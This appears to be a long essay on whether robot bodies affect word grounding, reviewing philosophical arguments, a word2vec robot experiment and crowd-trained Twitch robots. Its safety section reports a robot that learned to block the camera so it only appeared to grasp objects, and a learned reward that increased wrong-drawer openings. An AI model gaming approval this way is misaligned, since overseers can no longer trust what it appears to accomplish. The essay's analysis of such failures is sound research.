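Accounting is an easy case for Clark because numbers are the same for snakes and people, while words like "push" and "heavy" are harder cases. Compensation also has limits, since no brain can recover what its senses never registered. Clark's argument is about what is possible in principle, so it does not establish how much extra machinery a given body would need, or whether a robot with a small neural network could acquire it.

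One of Clark's own examples shows how much a body can simplify control. A factory robot that fits small parts together can have flexible rubber mountings on its arms, so that a slightly misplaced part slides into position. A robot without the rubber can do the same job, but it has to compute a series of visual corrections. The example is good support for the learnability claim, but it gives no reason to think that "insert" means something different to the two robots.

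### Meaning what other people mean

A robot might not need its own experience of a thing to understand the word for it, if other people settle what the word refers to. Nunes and Antunes summarise the best-known argument in this area, in which the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid its people call "water" seems the same but has a different chemical make-up. People on the two planets have the same thing in mind when they say "water", but they refer to different liquids because each planet has its own. Putnam concluded that what goes on inside a speaker does not by itself settle what a word refers to, and that grasping a meaning is largely a social matter.

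Applying this to robots requires the further premise that speakers who differ internally can refer to the same thing because they belong to one community. Many people who talk about gold could not tell it from a good imitation, but they still refer to gold because they rely on others who can. If a wheeled robot can rely on people in the same way, its word "walk" refers to walking even though it has no legs.

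Researchers disagree about whether machines can rely on people in this way. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that large language models lack the intentions needed to mean something, and that deferring to a community cannot replace those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from the human writing it derives from, though they think cases where a model refers to something new are a problem for this view.

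A photocopied letter has inherited meaning too, but the photocopier does not understand it. Nunes and Antunes make a related complaint about Putnam's two planets, where "water" has different meanings. They ask to whom it has those meanings. Harnad's problem was about meaning for the system itself, so the appeal to community only partly answers the meaning claim. It gives a good reason to deny that a robot's body determines what its words refer to, but leaves open what, if anything, the robot understands by them.

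### Building upward from a thousand words

Harnad objects to attaching a robot's movements to a ready-made representation of language. In a short note, *“Body Awareness”?*, he writes that nobody can ground a language model from the top down by connecting individual words to things in the world. He argues that the system must first use its own senses and actions to learn a grounding set, a set of words that can be used to define the rest.

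In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), an exchange with a Chinese language model, Harnad defines the smallest grounding set, which so far seems to contain about a thousand words, more exactly. It is the smallest set of words whose removal from the network of definitions leaves no circles. For example, a tiny dictionary might define "big" as "not small", "small" as "not big" and "giant" as "big person". A learner who already knows "not" and "person" can break the circle by learning either "big" or "small" from experience, and can then learn the other two words from their definitions. A real dictionary also has many minimal sets, and Harnad says that any one of them will do, so a learner can still reach "animal" through definitions if it isn't in the set.

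It follows, though Harnad does not say so, that two robots with different bodies could ground different sets of words and arrive at the same vocabulary. A robot on wheels could learn "walk" from a definition, provided it had grounded one complete set. Its understanding of "walk" would not be inferior for that reason, since Harnad holds that categories learned from experience and from definitions are both approximate. So someone can insist on sensorimotor grounding, as Harnad does, and still reject the meaning claim. The body must still be able to ground one complete set, and it is far from clear that wheels and a camera would be enough.

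The Vermont robots received finished word vectors and learned to move in response to a few of them, an approach Harnad rejects. He calls "toy-scale" grounding trivial. His standard is a robot whose words and actions nobody could tell from a person's over a lifetime, not just in a short test. He calls "hybrid" a weasel word for systems that combine a language model with a robot's senses, and he considers such a system at best a grounded toddler with a dictionary.

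A defender of the embedding route can reply that anchoring only some of the words may be enough. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a system's internal states relate to one another, and that language models probably capture important parts of it. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects this view too. But if Piantadosi and Hill are right, a language model has much of the structure needed for meaning before it is connected to a robot, and may lack only a limited number of links to the world.

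One robot might learn a thousand words by trial and error and then read a library, while another starts with what a language model has extracted from that library and then learns the same words the same way. If both can use definitions, it is hard to say what the first robot gained by learning the words before reading. Harnad could answer that the second robot's links to experience might affect only those thousand words and not the others. This is a fair objection, and an experimenter could test it. If a robot learned "horse" from experience and "zebra" only from text, and its links do affect other words, disabling its ability to recognise horses should also damage its ability to recognise zebras.

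Order may therefore matter less than Harnad says, but the number of anchored words matters a good deal, and a handful of anchored commands is far fewer than a thousand words. Similarity also carries less information than a definition. If the vector for "stroll" is close to that of "walk", a robot can infer that strolling is something like walking, but a dictionary would add that it is slow and unhurried.

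### Whether a robot can ground "hunger"

Hunger is a useful test because it depends more on what a body needs than on how it moves. Nunes and Antunes say that people can ground the word because they have a digestive system. A robot will never be hungry as a person is, but they think it can ground "hunger" if the word matters to its goals, for example if its job is to feed hungry people. This follows from their definition of grounding, in which a system updates its model of the world by experiencing situations where a word is relevant, and its goals determine what is relevant.

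Such a robot could learn to tell who is hungry, predict that they will eat and stop wanting food, and notice that something is wrong when a person claims to be starving straight after a large meal. These signs of understanding would count against the meaning claim. Nunes and Antunes say that first-hand experience is not needed to ground an expression, but they qualify this by saying that a shared kind of embodiment is crucial for communication, because it keeps people's experiences roughly alike.

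One could also give the robot a need of its own. A robot that detects a low battery, stops working and looks for a charger has a state that does some of what hunger does in an animal. If it called that state "hunger", it would have a first-person use for the word, but the word would refer to a shortage of electricity. This would not show that the robot felt anything. *Doing and Feeling*, on Harnad's website, contrasts the capacity to monitor and describe an internal state, which is computationally trivial, with the capacity to feel it.

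In *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett argues that a robot needs feelings like ours to share our meanings. Bennett starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that a speaker means something by intending a listener to believe it through recognising that intention. The listener must therefore work out what the speaker intends. In Bennett's mathematical model, the listener considers which goals would explain the speaker's behaviour, keeps those it would prefer in the speaker's place, and chooses the least specific of them. This works when the two have similar preferences. Bennett holds that preferences come from feelings and experiences, so those must be similar too.

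Suppose someone opens a cupboard and says "I'm starving". A person who has been hungry knows what the speaker wants. A robot that has never wanted food has no preference of its own to explain the remark, so it might infer the wrong goal. Bennett concludes that current language models mean nothing by their output, because no feelings drive them. Bennett proposes simulating human feelings in machines. Reward signals could stand in for those feelings if we set aside whether the machine is conscious. Bennett warns that a wrong balance of feelings could produce a machine that means what it says but whose meanings people cannot understand.

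Bennett's argument is weakest where it assumes that a listener must use its own preferences as a guide to the speaker's. The robot that feeds people could instead learn what hungry people want by watching them. Bennett grants that a system trained to imitate human preferences can be useful but denies that it means anything, so the disagreement is again about whether meaning requires a motive of one's own. Bennett also requires the two parties' feelings to be similar beyond some threshold but does not say what that threshold is.

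Bennett's conclusion, even if correct, does not fully support the Vermont argument. Different legs would matter only as far as they changed a robot's experiences and preferences, and two robots with identical bodies but different reward signals could fail to understand each other.

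## The 2019 experiment with six simulated robots

These debates leave open whether some bodies make it easier than others to learn what a word calls for, a question that an experiment can settle. Matthews and colleagues gave the same word vectors to six simulated robots with different bodies, trained each robot on five commands, and then gave it a sixth that it had never received.

### From a word to a movement

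The vectors came from Google's public *word2vec* collection, which has 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. Google computed the numbers from about 100 billion words of news text.

A small neural network controlled each robot. At its centre were five hidden neurons, units that each hold a number and pass it on through weighted connections. Every hidden neuron had connections to all five, itself included, so its value at any moment depended partly on the values a moment earlier. This gave the network a short memory. A command entered it before the robot moved:

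1. A single input neuron, which the paper calls the auditory neuron, passed the first of the 300 numbers to the hidden neurons and changed their values.
2. The second number followed and changed the values again, and so on to the end of the vector.
3. The software removed the auditory neuron's connections and attached the robot's sensors and motors.
4. The robot began to move. For 25 seconds of simulated time, the sensors fed the hidden neurons and the hidden neurons drove the motors.

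When the robot started to move, its only record of the word was therefore the state of five neurons. In one successful four-legged robot, two of these neurons seemed to encode whether to move, and the other three may have encoded the direction.

This channel is narrow and has two odd features. The network reads the 300 numbers as a sequence even though they have no natural order, so what it retains may depend on which numbers come last. The sensor readings also flow into the same five neurons that hold the command. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that these readings may overwrite the command while the robot is moving, and suggest giving each number its own input so that the whole vector stays available throughout.

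### Six bodies and three behaviours

One robot was a quadruped with a rectangular trunk. Each leg had a motorized hip and knee and a touch sensor in its lower half, for a total of eight motors and four sensors. A "minimal" robot consisted of two cylinders joined end to end by a hinge, with a touch sensor in each cylinder and a sensor for the hinge's angle.

The other four bodies were hollow balls, each with a motorised pendulum hanging inside from the top. Swinging the pendulum shifts the ball's weight and makes it roll. Two of the pendulums swung in a single plane, and the other two had a second joint that let them swing in two planes. In each pair, one ball had sensors for the position of its pendulum and the other had no sensors.

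The robots had to learn to move forward, move backward and stay put. The commands were "forward", "backward", "stop", "cease", "suspend" and "halt". At the start of each training run, the software randomly set aside one of the four words for stopping as the held-out word. The robot trained on the other five commands.

A robot scored higher on "forward" and "backward" the farther it finished from its starting point in the right direction, and higher on the words for stopping the closer it finished to that point. The route did not affect the score, so a robot that wandered off and came back counted as having stopped.

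The researchers trained the controllers by evolution. Each run kept a population of 50 controllers. In every generation the program copied each controller, altered one randomly chosen connection in the copy, and selected among the results by their total score on the five training commands. It also favoured controllers from younger lineages, so that older ones did not displace promising new ones too early. A run lasted 6,000 generations, or about 300,000 altered copies, and the researchers kept the best controller from each. They did 1,200 runs, 200 for each body.

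### Ruling out a robot that stands still by default

Three of the five training commands required the robot to stay still. A controller could therefore memorise the other two words and stand still in response to anything else. It would pass the test on an unheard synonym of "stop" without using any similarity between words.

To check for this, half of the runs for each body used scrambled vectors. The researchers shuffled the 300 numbers in each word's vector in a different order for each word, since a single order for all the words would have left every cosine unchanged. This removed the resemblances between words. In the sample printed in the paper, the cosine between "halt" and "stop" fell from 0.61 to −0.02. A robot can still memorise five scrambled commands, but the scrambled held-out word resembles none of the words it has learned. If standing still by default were the whole explanation,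 robots with scrambled vectors would pass the test as often as the others.

Both groups learned their training commands. For every body, robots moved significantly more on "forward" and "backward" than on the words for stopping, and how far they moved on those two commands did not depend significantly on which vectors they had. In four of the six bodies, robots with real vectors moved less on the held-out synonym of "stop" than robots with scrambled vectors did. The transfer was only partial, because in every body except the quadruped, robots with real vectors still moved more on the synonym than on the stopping words they had trained on.

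The paper describes a few quadrupeds as typical. One, with real vectors, stayed near its starting point the first time it received "halt". Another, with scrambled vectors, had learned all five training commands, but when it received the new word "cease", it walked off as if the command had been "backward".

Matthews and colleagues then retrained the quadruped on a set of commands with two words for each behaviour. They paired "forward" with the misspelling "foward", which has its own vector, and "backward" with "backwards". They dropped "halt", held out one of the three remaining words for stopping, and trained on the other two. Four of the six training commands called for movement, so a robot with a default habit would tend to move on an unfamiliar word. The quadrupeds with scrambled vectors went almost as far on the held-out word as on the movement commands. Those with real vectors did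 not move significantly more, in the statistical sense, on the held-out word than on the trained words for stopping.

This retraining is the best evidence in the paper that the robots used the resemblances between words, because their likely default now worked against them. The researchers also changed the reward for stopping to penalise all movement, not only the final distance from the start. That change cannot explain the gap between the two groups, because both had the new reward. A bigger limitation is that the researchers retrained only the quadruped, so the results for the other five bodies come only from the original, unbalanced commands.

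### A wooden quadruped

The experiments so far took place in a physics simulator, but the group also built a real quadruped from laser-cut wood and 3D-printed legs, with three joints in each leg and a cable for power. They trained controllers for a simulated, sensorless version of it, then transferred twelve of them, six from each treatment, to the real robot. Each controller had three seconds to respond to a command while a camera tracked the robot.

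The researchers acknowledge that the simulated behaviour did not transfer adequately to the physical robot. They name three controllers that at least made it move differently on "forward", "backward" and "stop". Two of these had trained on scrambled vectors, so the trial gives no sign that real vectors help a physical robot. Poor transfer from simulation is common in robotics and does not undermine the simulated results, but it means that the evidence for a link between body and word learning comes only from simulated bodies.

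### Significant in four bodies, not in two

Matthews and colleagues conclude that "morphology affects the grounding of the 'stop' commands" because real vectors made a significant difference in four bodies but not in the other two. This inference has a well-known flaw, since a significant result in one body and a non-significant result in another do not show that the effect differs between them.

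A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers call a result significant when its p-value falls below a threshold they have chosen. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) includes the mistake of concluding that the effects in two groups differ because one is significant and the other is not. In one of the paper's simulated examples, two groups of 20 have virtually the same correlation between two variables, but only one of the correlations is significant. To claim that two effects differ, a researcher has to test the difference itself.

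*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, a 2019 blog post, shows that a large difference between two p-values may not mean much. Suppose two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2, which most people would ignore, and 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. The results are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors (the usual unit of statistical uncertainty) from zero, so they are 1.5 apart. But the uncertainty of a difference is about 1.4 times that of either result, so the experiments differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, which often happens by chance.

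The same reasoning applies to the six robots. Suppose real vectors helped every body equally, and each test had a two-in-three chance of detecting the benefit. Four successes out of six would then be the most likely outcome, occurring about a third of the time.

The paper's cautious statistics make the problem worse. Because the researchers ran 56 comparisons, they used a correction in which the smallest p-value must pass a threshold 56 times stricter than usual, the next smallest one 55 times stricter, and so on. This makes false discoveries rare, but it also makes a real effect more likely to miss the threshold, and the claim about bodies depends on two effects having missed it. The results figure marks only p-values below 0.01, so a body at 0.02 would appear as a failure.

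The strongest contrast in the figure is between the two-joint ball with sensors and the version without them. The ball with sensors has the highest grade of significance, below 0.0001, on every marked comparison, while the version without sensors has no mark for the crucial one. With 100 runs in each group, that may well reflect a real difference. However, a p-value just under 0.0001 and one just over 0.01 would be closer together, in standard errors, than the two in the blog post.

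A direct test of the body's effect would not have needed new runs. For each body, one could calculate how much less the robots with real vectors moved on the unheard word than the robots with scrambled ones, then test whether that reduction varies between bodies by more than chance allows. Balls travel much further than quadrupeds, so the reduction should be measured as a share of the distance each body covers when told to move. The paper reports no such test. In 2020, Matthews and Bongard nonetheless cited the effect as established and reasoned similarly about their crowd-trained robots.

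### Which two bodies failed

If the bodies do differ, the two failures should have something in common. The paper's text does not name them, but the significance marks in its figure indicate which they were. Each ball has four marks for other comparisons. Two are for moving more on movement commands than on trained stopping words, once for each kind of vector, and two are for moving more on the unheard word than on the trained ones. A ball that benefited from real vectors would have a fifth mark. The one-joint ball with sensors and the two-joint ball without sensors have only four.

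The table shows this alongside the properties of each body. The training scores are medians over 100 runs and rise mainly with the distance a robot covers.

| Body | Joints | Sensors | Training score, scrambled vectors | Training score, real vectors | Real vectors helped on the unheard word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | 8 | touch | 1.84 | 1.90 | yes |
| Minimal | 1 | touch, joint angle | 5.30 | 5.43 | yes |
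| Ball | 1 | joint angle | 10.74 | 11.22 | apparently not |
| Ball | 1 | none | 11.48 | 11.20 | yes |
| Ball | 2 | joint angles | 10.55 | 10.84 | yes |
| Ball | 2 | none | 10.61 | 10.33 | apparently not |

No single property separates the robots that failed from those that succeeded. Sensors seem to hurt the ball with one joint and help the ball with two. The number of joints does not explain the pattern, since the minimal robot succeeded with one joint. Overall complexity does not explain it either, since the quadruped and the minimal robot are at opposite ends of that scale and both succeeded. The minimal robot also has sensors, which counts against the idea that sensors are useful only when there is a second joint to coordinate. If two of the four balls had failed at random, a crossed pattern like this would have come up one time in three.

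The training scores do not help explain it. The one-joint ball with sensors was the only body that scored significantly higher in training with real vectors, yet it was one of the two bodies that apparently gained nothing from them on the unheard word.

The bodies also differed in the size of their controllers. Every robot had five hidden neurons, and each sensor and motor adds five connections. By that count, the quadruped's controller had 90 connections to adjust and the one-joint ball without sensors had 35, and evolution altered them one at a time. Sensors and motors are part of a body's morphology, so one can fairly count any effect of controller size as an effect of the body. But it differs from the effect in the Vermont argument, which depends on whether the pattern of a body's movements fits the pattern of the words. A larger or better-trained network might remove the effect of controller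 size.

The study did not measure that fit. Its conclusion refers to an alignment between the sensor data that movements generate and the similarities among words, but the paper does not compare the sensor data from different commands. It infers the alignment from the fact that robots obeyed the unheard word.

### Only words for "stop"

The held-out word was always a synonym of "stop", so the test measured whether a robot moved or stayed still. Some bodies stay still much more easily than others. A quadruped stands still when its motors are steady, while a ball may roll when the weight inside it shifts slightly. If two controllers misread a word to the same degree, the ball could end up many lengths away while the quadruped barely moved. In training, the balls scored more than five times as high as the quadruped, which was the least mobile body and the only one that treated the held-out word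 like the trained ones.

Stability cannot explain why real vectors beat scrambled ones within a single body, because both groups of robots had the same body. But it could explain why the benefit was larger or easier to detect in some bodies than in others. The differences among the bodies would then reflect how physics magnifies errors, and would be weak evidence of how each body learns words. In favour of the learnability claim, all six bodies managed all three behaviours in training, so none failed for lack of physical ability.

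The words themselves also made the test easy. Matthews and colleagues list the cosine similarities among all six commands:

| | stop | cease | suspend | halt | backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cease | 0.50 | | | | |
| suspend | 0.38 | 0.57 | | | |
| halt | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | | |
| backward | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | |
| forward | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Each held-out word for stopping was closest to another word for stopping among the trained commands, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.57. Its similarity to the closest movement word was never above 0.17. A program that copied its response from the nearest trained word would therefore have responded correctly every time. Robots with five of the bodies still moved more on the held-out word than on the trained words for stopping, which suggests that the five-neuron controllers lost much of the information in the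 word vectors.

Holding out "backwards" or "forward", both among the balanced commands, would have been a more demanding test. It would have shown whether a robot could tell an unheard word for one direction from words for the other.

### When opposites are closer than synonyms

That test would have been harder, because the vectors for "forward" and "backward" are closer together than those for "stop" and "suspend". To match this structure perfectly, a robot would have to behave more similarly on "forward" and "backward" than on "stop" and "suspend". But a robot that follows the commands stands still for both "stop" and "suspend" and moves in opposite directions for "forward" and "backward".

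The effect of this can be calculated from the table. A perfectly obedient robot might end ten metres ahead on "forward", ten metres back on "backward" and at its starting point on the four words for stopping. Across the 15 pairs of words, its rank correlation between semantic distance and the distance between final positions would be 0.70. If the robot instead went forward on "backward" but obeyed every other command, the correlation would be 0.87. The disobedient robot has the better structural match by this measure, so a training method that rewarded only the match would give it the higher reward.

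The rewards kept the 2019 robots from making this mistake during training, and on the held-out word, the similarity between vectors happened to lead them to the correct response.

The problem is general, because opposites tend to appear in the same sentences. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared thousands of English words in pairs of synonyms and pairs of opposites, using embeddings ranging from word2vec to recent ones from OpenAI. Cosine similarities had much the same distribution for synonyms as for opposites.

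The vectors do contain some information about which words are opposites, but distance alone isn't enough to extract it. Luisto also trained programs to tell the two kinds of pair apart, and tested them on words that had not appeared in training. On the raw word2vec vectors, a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted numbers, was right 49 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing, while a small neural network was right 65 per cent of the time. On the larger OpenAI embedding, the linear classifier reached 52 per cent and the neural network 85 per cent.

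Word vectors can cause a robot trouble with synonyms as well as opposites. In *Evaluation of Word Representations in Grounding Natural Language Instructions*, Roesler, Aly and colleagues (2019) taught a physical robot five actions, each with two names, such as "lift up" and "raise" or "push" and "poke". They wanted the robot to handle a new name by relating it to one it already knew. They used word2vec vectors trained on much less text than Google's, and all ten names fell into one cluster instead of five pairs. The vectors showed that "raise" was probably an action and not an object, but did little to show which action. They still helped the robot with new synonyms, especially when combined with information about a word's grammatical category.

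Engineers have tried to repair the vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced a way to adjust finished vectors by pulling synonyms together and pushing opposites apart. The method needs lists of synonyms and opposites, so a person has to supply the distinction that the robot was supposed to get from the embedding. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) builds similar information into the vectors, which could then be used to distinguish synonyms from opposites with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the class of word. *Embodying Pre-Trained Word Embeddings Through Robot Actions* (2021) instead alters the vectors using data from a robot's own actions.

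Language models may make such repairs less necessary. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put pairs of words into short neutral sentences, ran them through three models of increasing size, and trained a simple linear classifier on the models' internal activity to identify the relation between the words. In Pythia, the smallest model, the classifier recognised opposites with at most 0.68 accuracy. In Llama 3.1, which has eight billion parameters, it reached 0.98. Opposites were the easiest relation to detect in every model. Synonyms were the hardest, with a peak of 0.74 even in Llama. A controller connected to such a model could in principle avoid confusing "forward" with "backward". But the classifier was given both words, whereas a robot that hears an unfamiliar command gets only one and has to work out which of its known commands to compare it with.

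## Robots trained and judged by online crowds

In the 2019 experiment, the researchers wrote a reward formula for each command, but nobody has such a formula for "be interesting". In three other studies, the Vermont group let strangers on the internet supply both the commands and the rewards through Twitch, a live video service where viewers comment in a chat window. Twitch users were already playing some games collectively by voting in the chat on the next move, and the robot studies borrowed this format. Viewers typed commands, watched simulated robots and voted on whether the robots had obeyed.

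Two of the studies came before the 2019 experiment and one came after it. The first used two bodies, the second used ten, and the third used thousands of robots whose bodies changed over time.

### Predicting the verdict on "jump"

The first results appeared in 2016 in Anetsberger and Bongard's *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind*. Their stream ran for 22 days, until hardly anyone was using it, and drew 424 participants. It alternated hourly between two robots. The simple one had three segments and two hinges and could move only forwards and backwards. The complex one had a three-part body with four legs and could move around the floor.

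Every three minutes, the most requested command became the current one. Viewers then watched the robot move in six different ways for 30 seconds each, and typed "y" or "n" to say whether it was obeying. The video reached them ten to twenty seconds late, so they also typed the first letter of the robot's colour, which changed each time, to let the software match each vote to the right robot.

The command had no effect on the robot, whose joints each swung back and forth in a rhythm that the software had picked at random. Learning began only after the stream had ended. Viewers had chosen "jump" 385 times, far more often than any other command, so Anetsberger and Bongard replayed the movements that viewers had judged on "jump" and recorded which body parts touched the ground at each moment. They then trained a small neural network to predict the crowd's verdict from these recordings, on a scale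 from −1 (every vote was "no") to +1 (every vote was "yes"). For each body, they repeated the training with 100 random splits of the recordings, using half for training and half for testing.

Almost 78 per cent of the recordings received only "no" votes, so the researchers gave the approved and rejected recordings equal weight to prevent a network from doing well by always predicting rejection. For both bodies, the trained networks predicted the votes better than networks with random connections, and better than the same networks did when the researchers shuffled the votes. Robots that spent less time touching the ground also received better votes, but the researchers could not tell whether the networks relied on that.

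Anetsberger and Bongard count a word as grounded when a robot can predict how people who understand the word will respond to what the robot does. Both robots passed that test for "jump", although neither had ever jumped in response to a command. The test involved only one word, so the network never had to distinguish "jump" from other words. The network did not receive the word as an input, so it would have made the same predictions if the command had been a nonsense syllable that the crowd used to mean leaving the ground.

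The study found no effect of the robot's body. Viewers asked both robots for similar things, and their votes were about equally consistent for both. Anetsberger and Bongard left the question of whether a body affects grounding to later work. They did notice that the most popular commands suited the robots. Viewers asked for jumping, walking and crawling much more than for actions like hand-clapping, which suggests that they adjusted their requests to what they saw the robots do. A vocabulary collected from such a crowd is therefore already partly fitted to the robots' bodies.

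### Ten bodies and one random number per word

The next stream ran for 31 days in July and August 2017. Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017) report in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* that 550 users issued 516 different commands and cast 12,247 votes on whether the robots obeyed. Of the ten kinds of robot, four were branching structures with between two and thirty segments. The others were a starfish, a crab, a table, a quadruped, a snake made of three blocks, and a ball with a pendulum inside.

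This time the robots did receive the commands, and they evolved. The software repeatedly picked two robots and compared their votes. If one had done better, a slightly altered copy of it replaced the other. Viewers could also "like" a robot, which helped it survive even if it disobeyed. Twitch Plays Robotics' *FAQs* page for viewers gives the example of a robot that jumps when the command is "do not jump" and so shows promise for another command. According to the same page, viewers earned more points if the robots later learned commands the viewers had proposed, which gave them another reason to propose commands the robots could learn.

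The software gave the robot each command as a single random number between −1 and +1. The number for "stop" might have been closer to the number for "move" than to the number for "halt". Because the numbers did not reflect how the words' meanings were related, there was no language structure for a body to match, and the study cannot test the Vermont argument about structural match. It can test only whether some bodies make the link between words, movements and votes easier to learn.

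The robots did not come to obey more commands over time. Mahoor and colleagues mainly blame forgetting, since robots that had evolved to obey one command often did badly on the next and died out. They therefore examined a different ability, using a network they call a critic. The critic does not control the robot but predicts the crowd's vote from a recording of what the robot did.

The researchers trained the critics on only two of the 516 commands. "Move" had received the most votes, but most were approving, which left few failures to learn from. To balance the data, they added the recordings for "stop" and reversed their votes, assuming that a robot rejected for "stop" would have been approved for "move". They reduced each recording to 100 moments, each described by four numbers, the average change in the joint angles and the three coordinates of the head's position. Two of the branching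 robots had too few approved examples, so the researchers used the other eight bodies, with 100 approved and 100 rejected examples from each.

The researchers reversed the votes, which supplied the one fact about language that the critics might otherwise have had to learn, that "stop" and "move" are opposites. The critics did not receive the command. They learned a single scale from what people call standing still to what they call moving.

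The critics predicted real votes better than shuffled ones for all of the eight bodies except the quadruped. The critics for the starfish and the table made the smallest errors. The starfish's critic was significantly more accurate than all the others except the table's, and the table's was significantly more accurate than those for the quadruped, the snake, the ball and one of the branching robots.

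Unlike the 2019 paper, this study tested the bodies directly against one another, so it is better evidence that they differ. Complexity is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the starfish and the quadruped both had four legs, eight cylinders, eight motors and 21 sensor readings. But the tests treat each body's 30 critics as independent results, although they all learned from overlapping parts of the same 200 examples. The tests show that the networks fitted one month's votes better for some bodies than for others, and another month's votes might have ranked the bodies differently.

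The difference may also come from the viewers. Mahoor and colleagues suggest that people may have been more certain about whether the starfish and the table were obeying, because of how those robots moved or because parts of the other robots' bodies blocked the view, but they did not check this. Viewers did disagree at times. When the command was "run", one voted against a blue robot, saying it was only walking, and another, who had voted for it, answered "thats how i run". If viewers are unsure what a body is doing, their votes will be hard to predict even if its sensors reflect its movements well. Although their title uses the word "dictates", Mahoor and colleagues conclude only that morphology may affect how well a crowd can train such a robot.

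### Safety as predicting approval

Mahoor and colleagues tie this ability to safety. In their example, a household robot breaks down a jammed door to fetch a book. Its makers then program it to leave doors intact, and a jammed door later stops it from fetching someone's life-saving medicine. No fixed rule about doors covers both cases, so they define a safe robot as one that, when given a command, can predict how people would judge the action it is considering. By this definition, the starfish and the table were the safest of the eight bodies.

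They add that prediction is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a robot might foresee disapproval and break the door anyway. Even the claim that it is necessary seems too strong, since a robot too weak to damage a door does not need to know anyone's opinion to leave it intact.

People can also approve of the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a robot by asking a person which of two video clips looked better. A robot meant to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A critic that predicted this person's approval perfectly would have rated the trick as safe.

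High average accuracy can also hide a particular mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a program that, like a critic, scores a robot's attempts from camera images. The robot had to open the middle of three drawers. Given one successful attempt and one failure, the program scored the success higher about 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, barely better than guessing. Luo and colleagues used these scores as the reward for further training in simulation, then tested the results on a physical arm. Success rose from 11 to 18 per cent of trials, and wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 24 per cent. Training instead with a reward for actually opening the right drawer raised success to 20 per cent and left wrong openings almost unchanged. The error scores for the starfish and the table are also averages,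 so they could not have revealed a mistake like this.

### Measuring behaviour with votes

The last study came closest to testing the match between bodies and language. Matthews and Bongard ran their stream from May 2019 to March 2020. In that time, 1,058 people typed in the chat and 827 voted. They proposed 641 commands, and the five most popular were "walking", "jumping", "running", "clapping" and "rolling".

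The robots received word2vec vectors one number at a time, as in the 2019 experiment, and both their bodies and their controllers evolved. Each robot was a branching set of cylinders with matching left and right sides and a pair of eyes to show viewers which way it faced. The population was always ten robots. Every 30 seconds the stream showed two of them given the same command, and viewers typed the colour of the one that obeyed it better. If one robot had more wins and fewer losses than another, the software deleted the weaker one and replaced it, half the time with an altered copy of the stronger robot and otherwise with a new random one.

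Matthews and Bongard used the votes to estimate behavioural distance. For any two commands, they found the occasions when viewers had compared the same two robots on both. Each vote on one command, paired with a vote on the other, either agreed about which robot was better or disagreed. The estimate is

b = 1 − (number of agreeing pairs) / (number of all pairs)

Suppose viewers compare a red and a blue robot on "dance" and on "dancing", which gives ten pairs of votes. If the same robot wins both votes in eight of the pairs, the distance is 0.2. The distance is 0 if the winner never changes within a pair and 1 if it always does. Random voting produces a distance of about 0.5.

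This avoids having to choose which sensors to compare, and it works for "be interesting" as well as for "walk". However, it compares which robots win, not how they move. A graceful robot might win on every command against one that keeps falling over, which would put all the commands at distance 0 even if the graceful robot did something different for each.

The measure can also show a match when robots ignore the words. If one robot always walks and another always stands still, whatever words they receive, viewers will prefer the first for "walking" and "running" and the second for "standing" and "resting". The behavioural distance is then 0 for walking–running and standing–resting, and 1 for the other four pairs. If the embedding also puts those two pairs closest together, the rank correlation between semantic and behavioural distance is 0.83. All of that agreement comes from the viewers,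 who know what the words mean.

At least one of the real robots responded differently to different commands. Matthews and Bongard describe it moving in similar ways on "walking" and "moving" and moving less on "stretching" and "standing". But they offer this as an anecdote, and they also found that most robots did well on only a few commands, as one would expect of robots that do much the same thing every time. Evolution had improved the robots very little, with a rank correlation of only 0.126 between a robot's age in generations and the votes it received. Giving some of the robots scrambled vectors, as the 2019 experiment did, would have shown how much of the match between command and movement came from the viewers.

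Roboticists now often replace the viewers with AI judges, which brings the opposite risk. An inconsistent judge could make two synonyms appear far apart in behaviour even though the robots had done exactly the same thing. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, asked AI models to score each of a set of recordings of real robots several times, changing only the wording of the instruction. When the rewording switched between describing an action and describing its goal, GPT-5.1 judged the same movement a success under one wording and a failure under another on 30 per cent of the recordings. Three other models did so on more than half. Smaller models trained specifically to score robots were much more consistent, contradicting themselves on 9 and 11 per cent.

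### A correlation that depends on the threshold

Across all pairs of single-word commands, Matthews and Bongard found essentially no relationship between semantic and behavioural distance (rank correlation 0.002). They attributed this to noise. Only 28,409 of more than two million robot showings received any vote. Most pairs had just one vote on each command, so the estimated distance could only be 0 or 1.

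They therefore repeated the calculation using only data that had received a minimum number of votes, and raised this threshold from 1 to 40. Significant positive correlations appeared over a wide range of thresholds above 12. The strongest was 0.247, at a threshold of 34. Over the same range, the number of command pairs fell from 7,262 to 188.

The reported result is the best of 40, which would normally exaggerate the effect. But the researchers corrected their p-values for the number of tests, and neighbouring thresholds gave similar answers, so the result does not depend on one lucky setting. The relationship is still weak, with semantic distance accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in the ranks of behavioural distance (0.247 squared).

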